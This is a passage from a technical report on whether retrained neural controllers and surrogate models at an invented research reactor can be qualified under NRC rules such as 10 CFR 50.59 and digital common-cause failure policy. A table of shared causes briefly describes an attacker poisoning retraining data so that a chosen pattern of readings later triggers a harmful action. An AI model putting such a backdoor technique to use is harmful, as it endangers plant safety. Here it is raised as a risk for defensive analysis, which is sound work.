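| Supplier version | A supplier can replace a component without notice | No hosted model; a purchased mathematics library, with a copy kept on site |

The "None" entries are useful because, if someone later gives the controller a language model that reads operating procedures, the record will show two new kinds of input. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A different fingerprint shows that the weights have changed, but not whether the change matters.

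The baseline includes data order and hardware because computers round after each step, so the order of a sum can affect its result. If each step is rounded to three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Training involves millions of sums, and parallel processors may not add the terms in the same order twice.

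Precision can also affect a single command. Suppose the rod's motor ignores any speed below 0.1 millimetres per second. A command of 0.0999 would leave the rod still, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, rounds it to about 0.1001, so the rod moves.

Staff can test the training part of the record by asking a colleague who was not involved to reproduce the network from it. If the fingerprints match, the record contains enough to repeat the training; if not, something varied that nobody wrote down. An exact match may be impossible on parallel hardware, in which case the stored weights are the only copy of the network that staff qualified.

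### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, users of Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model. The company had not meant to change the model's quality.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. That share grew on 29 August after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, and reached 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In late August, an incorrect server setting also began to corrupt output, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

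The third fault came from a repair. Claude writes by choosing each next piece of text from a list of probabilities. Parts of that calculation ran at different numerical precision and could give different results for which piece was most probable. Engineers rewrote the code to correct this and exposed a hidden compiler fault, which sometimes made the program choose from the wrong candidates. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. On 12 September, a week after the fix, Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

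If the baseline had recorded only the model's name and a fingerprint of its weights, the system would have matched it throughout. A full record would have shown the new traffic rules, server setting and selection code, but not that they were harmful. A reviewer might well have welcomed the new code as a correction. The compiler's version could have stayed the same, because the fault was already in it.

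Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as admitting that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine.

The invented controller is easier to check because it should always return the same speed for the same inputs and stored average. Each morning, staff could run 1,000 stored inputs through the installed computer and compare the results with the baseline to the last digit. This would catch a change in compiler settings or numerical precision if the change altered any of those results.

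A facility can check less of a hosted model. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, 100 daily checks will miss the faulty servers on about 45% of days. The facility usually cannot inspect the supplier's compiler or servers either. It can require notice of changes by contract, but the supplier cannot report faults it has not noticed.

### Continuous learning and the missing version

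If the invented controller adjusted its weights after every measurement, it would go through 21,600 versions in a six-hour day. Staff could store and fingerprint every version, since each takes up about 20 kilobytes and a day's worth would fit in some 440 megabytes. But by the end of a four-hour test, the controller would be 14,400 versions past the one it started with. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that when a system adapts in service, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete.

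Testing a frozen copy does not solve this, because that copy is not the one that keeps moving the rod. If the controller adopts new weights only after the copy passes, the facility can qualify the system again, but the system then learns in batches. Lim and colleagues' heated-loop experiment, which used fixed acceptance tests, worked roughly this way.

### Qualifying the procedure instead

Defenders of continuous learning can reply that staff should qualify the learning procedure and trust whatever it produces. Welding provides a precedent in the nuclear industry. An inspector cannot see every property of a finished weld, so engineers make test welds by a written procedure, cut them up for testing and record the ranges of metal, thickness and temperature within which the results hold. A welder who stays within those ranges can use the procedure without repeating the destructive tests.

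Retraining is harder to qualify than welding. A welding procedure keeps its materials within a specification, whereas retraining is meant to take in data that nobody has seen. The controller also influences the data it will be retrained on. If it holds power very steady, the following month's records will contain few disturbances, and the next version will learn less about them. Even with a qualified welding procedure, inspectors still examine many important welds one by one.

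The NRC's July 2026 proposal contains a closer precedent for analysis models. It would let an operator change certain safety analysis methods without prior approval if the NRC had already approved the operator's programme for checking that such models are credible. The agency describes this as moving from evaluating each model to evaluating the process that establishes its credibility. It expects the greatest benefit for new reactor designs, whose operators will want to update their methods as they collect data.

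This supports a limited version of the reply. The NRC rejects a single generic process and would approve one for each method of analysis. The operator would still have to finish checking a model before using it. The proposal also concerns models that analyse a plant, so it fits the invented surrogate much better than the invented controller.

Some arithmetic shows why the check on each version has to stay. Suppose staff train 60 controllers on different sets of old data and all 60 pass. If the runs are independent and future data resemble the old, staff can be 95% confident that the procedure produces a bad controller less than about 5% of the time. At a rate of 5%, the chance of at least one bad version in a year of monthly updates is

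1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Monthly retraining leaves time to test each version before installation, possibly under a change plan that the regulator has already reviewed, whereas continuous learning does not. Continuous learning would therefore require much stronger evidence about the procedure. To lower the bound to one bad version in 1,000, staff would need about 3,000 successful training runs, and the assumption about future data would still be untested.

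The reply works much better when little can change. Staff could freeze all 5,057 weights and let the controller adjust only two constants, one that multiplies the network's output and one that is added to the result. If each constant has 21 permitted values, there are 441 possible controllers, and staff can test every one in a simulator before any enters service. If all the weights could change, even two permitted values for each would give 2⁵⁰⁵⁷ controllers, or about 10¹⁵²². Staff would also have to test how the controller moves between settings and limit how often it does so, because switching can make a control loop unstable even if it is stable at every fixed setting.

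## Deciding whether an update needs the regulator's approval

Each retrained version of the invented reactor's controller or surrogate differs from the baseline, so the university has to determine whether it may install the new version without the regulator's approval. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests, and experiments", sets the criteria for this decision. The Atomic Energy Act requires a reactor's owner to seek a licence amendment before making a significant change, and it gives the NRC wide discretion to define "significant". The NRC issued the present criteria in 1999 because owners had applied the earlier ones inconsistently.

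The rule determines whether the owner or the regulator decides on a change, not whether the change is good. An owner may need approval for an improvement, but can make some changes without approval even if they slightly reduce safety. The rule also covers research reactors, although most of the guidance is written for power reactors.

### Applicability, screening and evaluation

Staff first check whether 50.59 governs the change. It does not govern changes that have more specific rules, such as changes to the quality assurance programme. Maintenance that returns equipment to its designed condition also falls outside 50.59. If a change would alter the technical specifications, the owner always needs a licence amendment.

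Next, staff screen the change by comparing it with the final safety analysis report (the "safety report"), which the owner has to keep up to date. The change needs a full evaluation if it could adversely affect a safety-related function that the report assigns to equipment, or how people perform or control that function. Changes to the report's methods of analysis may also need a full evaluation, as may tests and experiments that the report does not cover. If staff find nothing adverse, they record their reasons and make the change.

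The evaluation consists of eight questions:

1. Would an accident in the safety report become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
3. Would the consequences of an accident, in practice the radiation doses, increase more than minimally?
4. Would the consequences of a malfunction increase more than minimally?
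5. Could the change cause a different type of accident from those in the report?
6. Could it make equipment important to safety malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
7. Would it exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel's metal cladding?
8. Does it depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to set the design or analyse safety?

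If the answer to any of the eight questions is yes, the owner must apply for a licence amendment. If all eight answers are no, the owner may go ahead, but must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. Staff who retrain a controller every month could therefore make 24 updates before the NRC reads about the first.

### Guidance for digital equipment

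The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the American nuclear industry, publishes the main guide to these steps, NEI 96-07. The NRC endorsed it in 2000 through Regulatory Guide 1.187. But NRC inspectors found that some owners evaluated changes involving digital equipment inconsistently and documented their answers poorly. In 2018 the agency issued a notice, RIS 2002-22 Supplement 1, to clarify what an adequate assessment should contain.

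NEI then added Appendix D, *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), to its guide. The NRC endorsed the appendix, with clarifications, in the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.187, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2020). The agency issued a third revision in June 2021, according to its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

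Appendix D covers replacing one digital system with another, including in equipment that is not safety-related. Its examples of digital modifications include changes to data as well as to programs, so a new file of weights fits the description.

Introducing software does not automatically count as adverse at the screening stage. A simple change can pass if the device has a narrow function, engineers can test it comprehensively, and its failures stay within those of the device it replaces. A long operating history also helps. Most software changes to redundant safety systems do count as adverse, because identical software slightly raises the chance that the systems fail together. Appendix D gives two examples of small changes that could be adverse: adding a dead-band (a range of small deviations that a controller ignores) and replacing instantaneous readings with averages over time.

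At the evaluation stage, engineers usually cannot calculate how often software will fail. They can judge the likelihood of a software common-cause failure qualitatively, based on the features of the design, the quality of the development process, and the operating record of the software and hardware. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. For example, NEI says that thorough testing may compensate for a limited operating history if an analysis also accounts for the untested states.

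The assessment determines only whether the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low". It must be much lower than the likelihood of the single failures in the safety report, and comparable to that of failures from shared causes the report leaves out, such as calibration errors. This test is stricter than asking whether a failure is credible, because a failure counts as credible only if it is as likely as the malfunctions already in the report. A sufficiently low likelihood supports answering "no" to the questions about accident frequency, likelihood of malfunction, new types of accident and different results. Engineers should not use the method when replacing a reactor protection system or its internal logic.

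NEI and the NRC disagreed about what counts as a "different result". For example, a plant might replace two analogue pump controllers with two identical digital ones. Its safety report covers the loss of one pump, but a software defect could stop both. Losing both is a different result at the level of the pumps, but it may not be at the level of the whole plant if the report already analyses a worse loss of cooling and shows that the fuel survives.

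Broadly, NEI wanted to compare only the results in the plant's safety analyses, which would let owners make more digital changes without approval. NRC staff objected that the safety report contains other results too. In its 2019 draft guide, the NRC endorsed Appendix D only with exceptions. NEI then revised the text, and the NRC agreed that the revision resolved its exceptions. The revised appendix has about 20 pages on this question, more than on the other seven combined.

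### Retraining the controller

Retraining gives the controller responses it has never had before, so it differs from maintenance such as recalibrating a gauge, which restores a designed condition. The university would therefore have a weak case for skipping evaluation on the grounds that retraining is maintenance. It would have a stronger case for a controller that adjusts only two constants if the safety report already describes every permitted setting, because moving between those settings would then be part of normal operation.

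The retrained controller would probably not pass screening. Appendix D warns that a digital replacement may differ from the old system in its behaviour, response time and failure modes. Suppose a quiet month of data leads the network to stop responding to power deviations smaller than 0.3%. The controller now has a dead-band, but the change record mentions only a new month of data. Staff could find the dead-band by feeding in small deviations, but only if they thought to look for it.

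The answers to five of the evaluation's eight questions depend on the hardware limits and the analysis of unintended rod withdrawal, not on the weights. As long as that analysis holds, retraining cannot increase the consequences of an accident or malfunction, change the fuel's temperature limit, or push the fuel past that limit.

The same limits help to decide whether an update could create a new type of accident. The NRC groups accidents by their effect on the plant. An accident is of a different type only if it is about as frequent and significant as those in the safety analysis report and needs its own analysis, not just a revision of an existing one. An unusual pattern of rod movements still adds reactivity within limits that staff have analysed. The question about methods of evaluation does not apply, because the controller is not a method of evaluation.

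The question about accident frequency is much harder to answer. For a conventional controller, engineers would list the ways it could withdraw the rod by mistake, then check whether the modification adds to the list or makes any item more likely. They can't do this check for an update of 5,057 new weights, because nobody can list the ways a controller using those weights could make that mistake.

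A qualitative assessment would not fill the gap. The design has good features, including the hardware limits and the separate protection system, and the development process may be sound. But the new weights have no operating record, and the year of service with the old weights was effectively with a different controller. Testing could compensate only if it came with an analysis of the untested states, which is usually missing for neural networks. Formal proofs can supply some of that analysis, but only for the properties that staff thought to specify.

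Testing directly for a small increase in the rate of mistakes is impractical. Suppose the old version withdraws the rod by mistake once in ten years and staff know this rate exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase at the usual 95% confidence level, they would need to simulate about 6,400 years of operation for each monthly update, long enough for the old version to make about 640 such mistakes.

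Staff can partly answer the question about malfunctions. Retraining does not change the protection system. The new version could wear out the rod drive sooner if it reverses the drive's direction more often, but staff can count the reversals in a simulator. They cannot estimate how likely the controller itself is to malfunction, for the same reason they cannot estimate the accident frequency.

Whether staff judge that an update creates a different result depends on which side of the NEI dispute they take. Consider an update that runs the reactor 2% above its intended power while operators keep re-centring the light rod. At the level of the controller, this is a malfunction that no one listed. At the level of the plant, the safety report may already show that the fuel can run indefinitely at any power below the 110% trip setting, even at the worst local hot spot, in which case the result is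 not new. For a learned controller, the plant-level reading may be the only one that staff can apply, since it does not require a list of failures. It also relies far more on the plant's safety analysis, which a learned surrogate may have helped produce.

The university could avoid some of these difficulties when it first applies for permission. Its safety report could assume that the controller will withdraw the rod by mistake once a month, and show that the protection system copes. A later version would then need approval on this point only if it did worse than once a month, which a simulator or the plant's own records could reveal fairly quickly. This has a price. If the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, the report must accept

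12 × 0.0001 = 0.0012 unprotected events per year

instead of the 0.00001 that would follow from one demand in ten years. The university would need a better protection system, or an analysis showing that the fuel survives even without a trip. But the assumption would remain valid through many retrainings, because it claims so little for the controller.

### Retraining the surrogate

The question about methods of evaluation applies to the surrogate if the safety report relies on it. Under the rule, changing an element of a method is a "departure" from that method unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Switching to another method is also a departure unless the NRC has approved the new one for that use. The NRC adds that an owner who documents a revision as a switch cannot justify it by showing that its results are conservative or essentially the same.

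These tests don't specify whether retraining changes an element of a method or replaces the method. If the weights are the method, the university needs approval every month. Treating them as an element seems more natural, because each version approximates the same simulation and comes from the same training procedure. The university would then have to show that the results are conservative or essentially the same, including for experiments it has not yet run.

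In this context, "conservative" means leaving less margin than before. Suppose the limit is 500 °C, and the old surrogate predicted 440 °C for a sample while the new one predicts 428 °C. The margin has grown from 60 to 72 degrees, so this is a departure unless the two predictions are close enough to count as essentially the same. That is true even if 428 °C is the more accurate figure. A prediction of 452 °C would be acceptable because it reduces the margin.

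Monthly retraining will normally raise some of the surrogate's predictions and lower others. If staff adopted only versions that lowered none, its predictions would become steadily more conservative and eventually rule out safe experiments, even though the model is meant to become more accurate. The 1999 rule deliberately allowed owners only a little flexibility where results became less conservative, because the NRC wanted to keep control of the margins on which it had based its licensing decisions.

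Retraining also complicates the evaluation of other changes. NRC staff advised in 1997 that engineers judging a plant modification should analyse the plant before and after with the same valid method, and that comparing results from two different methods is not valid. If the university evaluates a new cooling pump in November, it should run the analysis with and without the pump using the November weights. Otherwise a ten-degree difference might come from the retraining rather than the pump.

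The university can avoid most of this by using the surrogate only to screen experiments and naming the detailed simulation as the method of evaluation in its safety report. Retraining the surrogate would then not change that method.

### How small increases add up

NEI 96-07 gives engineers a working figure for "minimal". If they calculate the change in an accident's frequency, they may treat an increase of up to 10% as minimal. If every monthly update used the whole allowance, after 24 updates the frequency would be

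1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.85

times its original value. An accident expected once in 100 years would then be expected about once in ten, although each update had passed.

This can happen because staff compare each version with its predecessor, not with the version that the NRC originally reviewed. They do so because, under 50.59, the safety report includes the effects of changes that the owner has already evaluated, even those made since the report's last formal revision. If staff used the original baseline every time, a second increase of 10% would bring the total to 21%, and the change would fail.

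NEI 96-07's formula for radiation doses is safer than its allowance for accident frequency, which has no comparable ceiling. A dose increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. After 24 increases of the maximum size, 92% of the gap would be gone, but the dose would still be below the limit.

All 24 updates could make things worse because they share a training procedure, so their errors may be in the same direction. For example, if staff choose each version for how closely it follows the power target, they may gradually favour more aggressive rod movements. If they train on a sliding window, old upsets drop out of the data. Since staff cannot detect a 10% increase by testing, they could approve the whole series in good faith. If half of the updates instead raised the frequency by 10% and half lowered it by 10%,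 it would end about 11% below where it started.

The university could prevent this by making its own rule to compare every candidate with both the qualified baseline and the version in service, and to apply the 10% allowance to the total increase since the baseline. Such a small change would still be hard to measure, but small increases become easier to detect once they have added up. Detecting a doubling of the rate, for instance, takes far fewer simulated accidents than detecting a 10% rise.

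NRC staff have long recognised the issue of cumulative risk in changes that they review themselves. A draft guide on using risk estimates in licensing, under revision in 1997, required that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" be small (NRC, 1997). In July 2026 the agency proposed adding numerical risk limits to 50.59 as well.

### The July 2026 proposal

The NRC's proposed change to 50.59 would let owners use calculated risk to answer the questions about accident frequency and likelihood of malfunction. It would also let them change some methods of evaluation without prior approval. Neither change was in force by the end of October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, was finalised at that time, the first major reactor rule under the same executive order.

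The risk provision would rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to an accident. For existing power reactors, the two main results are the frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. In 1999 the NRC declined to let owners use such results in 50.59 evaluations, but it now considers the technique mature. It argues that a very small calculated increase in risk should not by itself require a review, and that using numbers would make decisions more consistent. Owners could still use engineering judgement as they do today, and the other six questions would remain.

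Under the proposed limits given by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a single change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year to the large early release frequency. The cumulative risk would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early release.

A cumulative limit is an improvement, but it may miss a single component that is getting worse. Suppose mistakes by a power reactor's learned controller contribute 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency, and 24 updates each raise that contribution by 10%. The largest single step is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, well within the limit for one change. The total increase is about 8.9 × 10⁻⁷, which would exceed that limit if the owner made it all at once. A cumulative limit on the plant's total risk would not stop the series either. A plant that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵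 could make 160 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching 10⁻⁴, which is more than 13 years of monthly updates.

A more basic obstacle is that the risk model must fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier application. A model that covered retraining would need a failure probability for the new weights, and the Canadian, British and American regulators agree that no method exists for producing one. An analyst could enter a pessimistic value, but it would be the same before and after the update, so it could not show whether the update had made things worse. Research reactors may not have a suitable risk model. The NRC asked the public whether the revised rule would work for facilities with digital systems.

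The NRC (2026) accepted a risk-based alternative to the eight questions in Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June 2026. The alternative applies to new plants licensed under an industry method that builds the safety case around risk.

The second change would let owners revise evaluation methods under an approved programme for checking models. A proposed section, 10 CFR 50.221, would require three kinds of check. Verification tests whether a model solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong it could be.

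The NRC argues that the present rule discourages owners from adopting better analysis. Computers have become far more powerful since 1999, and newer models can be more realistic than those in many plants' original safety reports. But replacing an old model can require an amendment. The agency cites similar moves elsewhere, including 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on judging the credibility of computer models. Under a separate arrangement, medical regulators approve some planned software updates in advance.

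For the surrogate, this would mean comparing each new version with reality instead of with the previous model. The university would specify what the surrogate is for, which cases it must pass and how large an error it may have. A new version that correctly lowered a prediction from 440 to 428 °C could go into use. One whose error for unusual samples had grown from 30 to 80 °C should fail, provided the test cases included such samples. The checks would have to be stricter where an error could do more harm. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, owners could approve only low- or medium-risk models in this way, so a surrogate used to judge whether fuel will overheat might not qualify.

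The programme would cover analysis methods but not control software, so the university would still have to answer the questions about how a retrained controller might fail. The committee wants the NRC to state explicitly that "modeling and simulation" includes digital twins. A programme could then cover a twin's predictions of temperature or neutron flux, but not its control function if the same twin also sent commands to a control rod.

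The committee supports both changes but has reservations about each. An owner using the risk provision must also show that the change preserves safety margins and defence in depth. Owners are expected to document this under the draft guidance, which contains little help on how to judge it. NRC staff now check such judgements when they review an amendment, but under the proposal owners would make them alone. The committee therefore recommends that early audits and inspections focus on changes that owners have approved themselves.

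The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports advanced reactors, also complained about the speed of the process. It asked for 30 extra days to respond to the proposal, which is about 550 pages long and has 42 specific questions for the public. The NRC's August presentation and Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) both still gave the original deadline.

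The committee is less sure than the NRC that the modelling programme would benefit new reactor designs. It thinks that established suppliers, with decades of data, would find the programme easier to use, and that the draft guidance seems to be written for existing plants. This doubt applies strongly to the invented surrogate, because validating a model requires measurements and a small research reactor may have too few sensors in its core to provide them. The university could compare each new version with the detailed simulation, but that would show only that the surrogate still copies the simulation, including any errors.

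## Analysing failures common to every copy

Engineers often make safety equipment more reliable by duplicating it. In the invented reactor, the protection software acts on the median of three power readings, so one faulty detector cannot block a shutdown. Redundancy protects well against parts failing at different times, but not against a mistake that every copy contains. If three computers run the same program and it mishandles a certain sequence of readings, all three will make the same error together. This is a common-cause failure, and a supplier who sends one update to many controllers creates the conditions for it.

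### How a shared cause cancels redundancy

Take two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down alone, and suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of demands, or once in a million. The beta-factor model allows for shared causes. It divides each channel's failure probability, Q, into a fraction β from causes that disable every channel and a remainder from causes that affect only one. Then

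P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

If β is 5%, this comes to 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 failures in a million demands. The shared cause accounts for 50 of the 51, so adding two more identical channels would reduce the total only to 50. Halving β would reduce it to 26.

The model assumes that all channels have the same failure probability, that a shared cause always disables every channel, and that the remaining failures are independent. It also assumes that β stays constant, so past records can be used to predict future failures. For pumps and valves, analysts can estimate β from records of how often they failed together. Software fits the model less well. Identical programs with the same inputs and internal state fail together, so for a software defect β is close to 1 and a second channel adds almost no protection.

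Analysts also have little data on how often digital equipment fails at all. In June 2026, Idaho National Laboratory was still recommending that the NRC consider adding digital failures to its standard reliability database. The recommendation appears in the laboratory's study of American operating records for the NRC, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*.

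Some researchers calculate the probabilities anyway. In *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed methods to estimate software failure probabilities, one of which traces failures to human errors during development, and then applied standard and modified beta-factor models. In a generic model of a pressurised-water reactor, they replaced the existing shutdown and emergency systems with digital ones that had four redundant divisions. The calculated probability that the shutdown system fails fell from 4.3 to 1.3 per million, and the calculated core damage frequency from ordinary disturbances fell by 46%. About 95% of the remaining shutdown failures came from control rods failing together, a mechanical common cause.

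The comparison provides only limited evidence about software. The original emergency system had two divisions, so the researchers changed the amount of redundancy as well as the technology. Software defects contributed little because their estimated failure probabilities were very low to begin with, and NRC staff do not accept such estimates for the most important systems.

### Assuming that the failure happens

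The NRC reasons that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but that engineers can still work out their effects. It therefore asks what would happen if such a failure occurred. Its instructions to staff who review applications are in Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

A digital system may be vulnerable if its redundant divisions have any of the following:

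- identical requirements or designs
- identical copies of software
- unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions or emergent behaviour, especially where systems are connected or share resources.

Reviewers first check how important the system is to safety. Reactor shutdown systems always need a detailed assessment, whereas equipment with no significant safety role may need only a simple failure analysis. The hypothetical controller would fall between the two, because it can directly change the reactor's power. If a system is connected to a more important one, the applicant has to use the methods appropriate to the more important system.

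For a detailed assessment, the applicant assumes that a defect disables the same function in every division. Engineers then calculate what would happen to the plant if each accident in the safety report coincided with that failure. If the shutdown software sends no signal after a loss of cooling, for example, they look for other equipment or operator actions that would stop the reactor in time.

A conventional safety analysis starts from pessimistic conditions, but engineers analysing a common-cause failure can use realistic starting power and temperatures and count on equipment that the defect does not affect. They need not assume a second accident. The NRC allows this because it considers common-cause failures less likely than the events a plant's design must withstand. The limits on the outcome are also more lenient. After a disturbance expected during the plant's life, the radiation release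 must stay within 10% of the dose guideline and the reactor's coolant boundary must remain intact. After a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline, but both the coolant boundary and the containment must remain intact.

A defect can also make equipment act when it should not. Engineers analyse this spurious action separately, as the event that starts the trouble, assuming no other accident is under way. Staff usually notice it because instruments on the affected equipment show that it has moved, but it may happen only in particular plant conditions, so the first tests may miss it. It can also be worse than a complete failure, because if only one division of an emergency cooling system starts and the display shows that the whole system has started, operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started.

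An applicant can avoid analysing the consequences of a failure common to every copy by ruling that failure out. One way is to build in diversity, so that different parts of the system can each perform the function alone. Those parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the function, or engineering tools that could introduce a fault into all of them.

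Testing is another way, but only very simple devices can pass, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. Applicants may propose other techniques, such as a watchdog timer that does not depend on the main software and moves equipment to a safe position when that software stops responding. For less important systems, they can use the qualitative assessment that owners also use under 50.59.

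If none of these works, the applicant can show that the consequences are acceptable, provide another means of protection, or argue that the failure adds little to the plant's risk.

### The 1993 and 2023 policies

The last of those options is recent. Regulators have worried about common-cause failures in protection systems since the 1960s, and the NRC adopted a policy for digital systems in 1993. If a postulated failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, proposed on behalf of the NRC's staff that applicants should also be able to use calculated risk. The Commission, which heads the agency, agreed in May 2023 and made some edits. The final text, in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital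 I&C Systems*, has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of the facility with the new digital system in place, in a way that matches the system's importance to risk.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure by realistic methods, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The assessment must show that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant to risk. If it is significant and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection.
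4. The control room must have independent, diverse displays and controls with which operators can start critical safety functions by hand. The applicant may propose something else if the design is equally safe.

The Commission went further than its staff on the fourth point. Dorman had thought risk arguments impractical there, because operators without independent controls could not take over when the digital system failed.

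Analysts usually set the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and calculate how much the plant's risk rises. The NRC treats a failure as not significant if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency and less than 10⁻⁷ per year to the large early release frequency.

Consider a digital system that starts a backup pump at a power plant. The pump is needed once in 100 years. If it does not start, a second automatic system copes in all but one case in 1,000, and operators rescue all but 4% of the cases that remain. With the digital system assumed to have failed, the added core damage frequency is

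0.01 × 0.001 × 0.04 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

which is below the limit. But if the same defect also blanks the displays that the operators need, the last factor becomes 1. The total is then 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit.

### The dispute over the policy

The nuclear industry wanted a larger change. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, Campbell (2022) argued to the NRC on behalf of NEI that the 1993 policy came from three concerns: nuclear plants had little experience with digital controls, standards did not cover digital design, and guidance on software development was lacking. He said that thirty years of work in nuclear power, aviation and other industries had dealt with all three.

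Campbell also reported that one utility's digital upgrades to feedwater and turbine controls had cut the associated reactor trips by 74% to 95%. This is good evidence that digital controllers can reduce demands on protection, but little evidence of whether digital protection works when a demand comes, which was the main concern of the 1993 policy.

Campbell's argument about requirements is stronger. Research had found that mistaken requirements were the leading contributor to plant events. If engineers build a safety system and its diverse backup from the same mistaken requirement, both will do the wrong thing, and both will pass tests against that requirement. Diversity also adds equipment and complexity, and Campbell cited aviation experts who linked such complexity to accidents.

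He proposed relying more on modern hazard analysis, in which engineers search a design systematically for unsafe interactions. Researchers had given teams real designs without telling them about known defects, and the teams found the defects. The method can therefore catch mistakes that older methods missed, but a trial with known defects cannot measure how many unknown ones remain.

The NRC's main reason for keeping the postulated failure is that uncertainty. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to estimate how often digital common-cause failures occur, but that a calculation that assumes the failure can allow for the uncertainty. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, staff added that nobody can ensure a design is completely free of such failures. NEI objected that a probability of 1, together with other pessimistic assumptions, could distort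 the results, and asked to use best estimates. The staff refused, but reviewers may accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant justifies it.

Each side got part of what it wanted. Diversity is no longer the only remedy, and staff added the watchdog timer as an example at NEI's suggestion. But applicants must still start by assuming a failure they may consider very unlikely. Regulators outside the United States also see a need for defence in depth and diversity, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

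The rules are still changing, and not all in the same direction. In December 2025 the NRC proposed a binding requirement that safety systems at power reactors address common-cause failures from any source. In November 2026 it sought comments on draft guidance meant to encourage digital upgrades. The draft removes wording that seemed to bar owners from modifying or replacing reactor protection systems (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026).

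The three concerns that Campbell considered settled are open again for learned controllers. There is hardly any experience of operating them in reactors, nuclear standards for AI are not expected soon, and there is little guidance on what evidence a retrained network needs. Even someone who accepts the industry's case for conventional software therefore has reason to keep postulating a common-cause failure when analysing a learning agent.

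### Shared causes in learned systems

Conventional copies share a program. Learned systems can share a defect in several other ways, some of which leave no common file to compare.

| Shared cause | How one defect could reach every copy |
|---|---|
| Base model | Several facilities adapt the same language model, and each version misreads the same ambiguous instruction |
| Training set | Networks of different designs learn from records with no pump failures, so none has learned how to respond to one |
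| Simulator | A wrong fuel property teaches a controller the wrong response, and tests in the same simulator then pass it |
| Supplier | A server or compiler fault corrupts the output of models that have different weights |
| Fleet update | Identical new weights reach every site on the same day |
| Poisoned data source | An attacker alters records that every site uses for retraining, so that a chosen pattern of readings later sets off a harmful action |

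Only the fleet update necessarily produces identical copies. Two sites that train their own networks on the same records will have files with different fingerprints, so a reviewer looking for identical software will find none. The shared data still matter because they take the place of a written specification. A gap in the data resembles the mistaken requirement in Campbell's argument, and a second network trained on the same records may have the same gap. Researchers can measure how often differently built models make the same mistakes.

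The usual ways of ruling out a failure mostly do not work for a neural network. There are far too many combinations of inputs to test, and because the invented controller also keeps a 60-second average, testers would have to cover sequences of inputs too. Two networks cannot count as diverse if a fault in a shared training program or simulator could affect both. The qualitative assessment is allowed for a controller of moderate importance, but new weights have no operating record to support it.

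The rest of the procedure carries over well. An analyst who assumes that the controller has failed doesn't need to estimate its reliability. The analysis of unintended rod withdrawal already makes this assumption, so it remains valid when staff retrain the model.

The same exercise has a less welcome result for the surrogate. If staff assume that its temperature estimates are wrong, they need the detailed simulation to approve any experiment, and that simulation must not contain the same mistake.

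### Ten reactors with one update

Suppose ten universities run reactors of the same type as the invented one. A central team retrains the controller every month on pooled data and sends the same weights to all ten. We assume that 5% of updates are bad, meaning they would soon force a reactor to shut down. If each site trained its own controller instead, we assume the same share would be bad and the sites' mistakes would be independent.

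| In a given month | One shared update | Ten independent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites with a bad version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no site has one | 95% | 60% |
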